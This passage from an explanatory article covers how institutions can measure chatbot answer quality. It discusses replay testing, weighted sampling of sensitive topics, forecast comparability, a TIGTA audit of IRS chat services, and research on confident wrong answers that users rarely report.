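| Helpline records | Whole problems, with circumstances | Few questions that the website already answers; nobody who avoids phoning; often a staff member's summary instead of the caller's words |
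| A pilot | Real conversations with the chatbot | Volunteers, people trying it out of curiosity, and sometimes a narrow range of subjects |

Testers should turn each search term into full questions, one for each thing the person might have meant. Someone who typed "council tax student" may want to know whether students pay, how to prove student status, or what happens when one flatmate has a job. Helpline callers supply these details, but their questions tend to be harder, because many people with easy questions have already found the answer online.

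Searches and calls therefore give different traffic shares, and testers can calculate an overall failure rate with each. If the rate is 2% with the shares from searches and 4% with those from calls, the institution should report both until it has logs of its own chatbot's conversations. A pilot provides the first logs, as GOV.UK Chat's pilots did, and the institution can replay those conversations before opening the service to everyone.

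### Drawing more heavily from sensitive slices

Uniform replay gives a sensitive slice no more questions than its traffic share. Testers can draw extra questions from that slice and then correct for having done so. If slice i has traffic share wᵢ, and the new version gives xᵢ bad answers to the nᵢ questions drawn from it, the estimated overall failure rate is

θ̂ = w₁x₁/n₁ + w₂x₂/n₂ + … + wₖxₖ/nₖ

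Suppose a city can mark 600 replayed answers.

| Slice | Traffic share | Questions replayed | Bad answers | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evictions | 0.5% | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.15% |
| Benefit appeals | 2.5% | 150 | 15 | 10% | 0.25% |
| Everything else | 97% | 300 | 6 | 2% | 1.94% |
| All | 100% | 600 | 66 | | 2.34% |

The chatbot got 66 of the 600 questions wrong, or 11%, but it would fail on only about 2.3% of real traffic. The test included 150 questions on evictions, compared with about three in a random sample of 600, so testers know the failure rate on eviction questions to within about seven percentage points. The 2.3% estimate is slightly less precise as a result, with a margin of error of 1.5 points instead of 1.2.

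Testers can also update the estimate when traffic changes. If a ban on evictions ends, and the share of questions about evictions rises to 5% while the share of every other topic falls, the forecast becomes 3.6%. Testers don't have to mark any more answers, as long as the new questions about evictions resemble the old ones. If the law on evictions has changed too, the 30% figure is out of date.

A program usually has to sort the logs into slices, and it will make mistakes. A tenant's message that "he's put a new bolt on my door" may end up in the slice for everything else. If a tester later recognises that the message is about an eviction, it should still keep the weight of the slice it came from, or the estimate will be biased. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark made from real long-running conversations, follows this rule by permanently recording which group each message came from. It also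 keeps a proportional sample of messages separate from a sample chosen because the messages seemed likely to depend on something said much earlier. The proportional sample is needed to show how common such messages are, and the second to supply enough of them for precise results. A simple average over both samples would not describe either one.

Testers can also give each input its own probability of selection instead of using fixed slices. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of language models that work with code, compares methods that do this. Some give riskier inputs a higher probability and then correct for the oversampling with weights, as importance sampling does.

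If a model judge marks the answers, its error rates may also differ between slices. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same weighted sum as above, but estimates those rates separately for each slice.

### Keeping forecasts comparable

An operator can learn from a forecast only by measuring the same thing before and after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy, not counting the effect of other safeguards. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the replay procedure had changed too much for a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts.

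OpenAI replayed the same kind of conversations through GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared the two simulations so that errors affecting both would largely cancel out. It forecast that the newer model would have about the same average rate of violations as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. In a separate check, the simulated rates for GPT-5.5 differed from its real ones by a median factor of 1.2.

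A public institution will also want to improve its marking rules, for instance when lawyers decide that an answer should be marked wrong if it omits the deadline. It can still check its forecast if it marks one batch of answers under both the old and new rules.

### What the IRS measured

Many institutions count conversations after release without checking the answers. In *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), TIGTA, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, audited the chat services in one part of the IRS, the US tax authority. The services help people with unpaid tax or missing returns. A chatbot handles the first questions, and users can then move to a live chat with an employee.

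The IRS chatbot gives preprogrammed responses on set topics and does not use generative AI, so it can't invent a rule. But its responses can be incomplete or out of date, and the IRS had no way of knowing how often they were.

The IRS counted chatbot sessions and live chats, and recorded how long people waited and how long employees took. It had no performance measures and had never assessed whether the services were accurate or effective, yet it made live chat permanent in June 2025. Some of its figures were plainly wrong. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed no more than three.

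Employees recorded whether each live chat ended in a resolution, and by the auditors' count 46% did. This figure covers chats with human employees and doesn't measure the chatbot's answers. The auditors included about 137,000 chats that users had abandoned before reaching anyone. The IRS leaves these out, which would raise the rate to 58%. Neither rate is reliable, because the reports contained about 22,600 more resolution codes than live chats.

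The chatbot had a two-question survey for users who did not go on to a live chat. It thanked them and told them the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service. When the auditors asked for the results, officials said they did not collect or review them.

The auditors then tested the chatbot themselves. They followed 206 paths through its menus and found that 29 responses, or 14%, needed improvement, for example because a link was broken or a form came without instructions. They also typed 53 terms into its search box. For 44 of them, or 83%, the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response, and in some cases it displayed computer code. The combined rate of problems across all 259 tests is 28%, which hides how much worse the search box did than the menus. The auditors chose the terms, so 83% is not the failure rate for real searches. The Spanish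 version had no search box.

TIGTA made nine recommendations, and the IRS agreed to all of them. They include checking the accuracy of the chat data, setting numerical standards for effectiveness, surveying people after live chats, and letting chatbot users leave written comments. The auditors also told the IRS to repair the faulty responses and add a search box in Spanish. They did not specifically recommend having experts mark a random sample of the chatbot's answers, though the new standards could include this. Staff could instead review every stored response of a scripted chatbot, but a generative chatbot has no stored list of responses, so its operator would have to sample.

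### Why users don't report confident errors

A survey or a resolution rate can reveal a broken link, because the user notices it. It is much less likely to reveal a confident wrong answer. Such an answer can leave the user satisfied, as with the New York owners who hoped to refuse cash, and the conversation then counts as resolved.

These measures can improve as a chatbot gets worse. Suppose a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and declines the other 100, and everyone who gets an answer leaves satisfied. Its resolution rate is 90%. If a new version gives plausible but wrong answers to those 100 questions, the rate rises to 100%.

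Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to identify failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations and check whether the user gave any sign of a problem. The model found some kind of failure in about 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in 12% the failure was clearly visible. The rest were mixed. One common pattern, which they call the confidence trap, was a wrong answer that the chatbot stated with complete confidence and the user accepted.

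The 79% partly reflects how people use chatbots. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to object within the conversation. In longer conversations, 50% of failures came without any sign from the user. The definition of failure was also broad and included answers that missed what the user wanted.

Four newer models answered 2,000 of the single-message requests, and failures fell from about 42% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that is almost inevitable when the user writes only once, so the result provides little evidence about whether people notice when newer models fail.

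Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can run the code to see whether it works. People who ask about benefits can't test an answer this way. If a chatbot gives 500 wrong answers a month and users object to 12% of them, the institution will hear about only 60. It therefore also needs experts to grade answers that nobody complained about.
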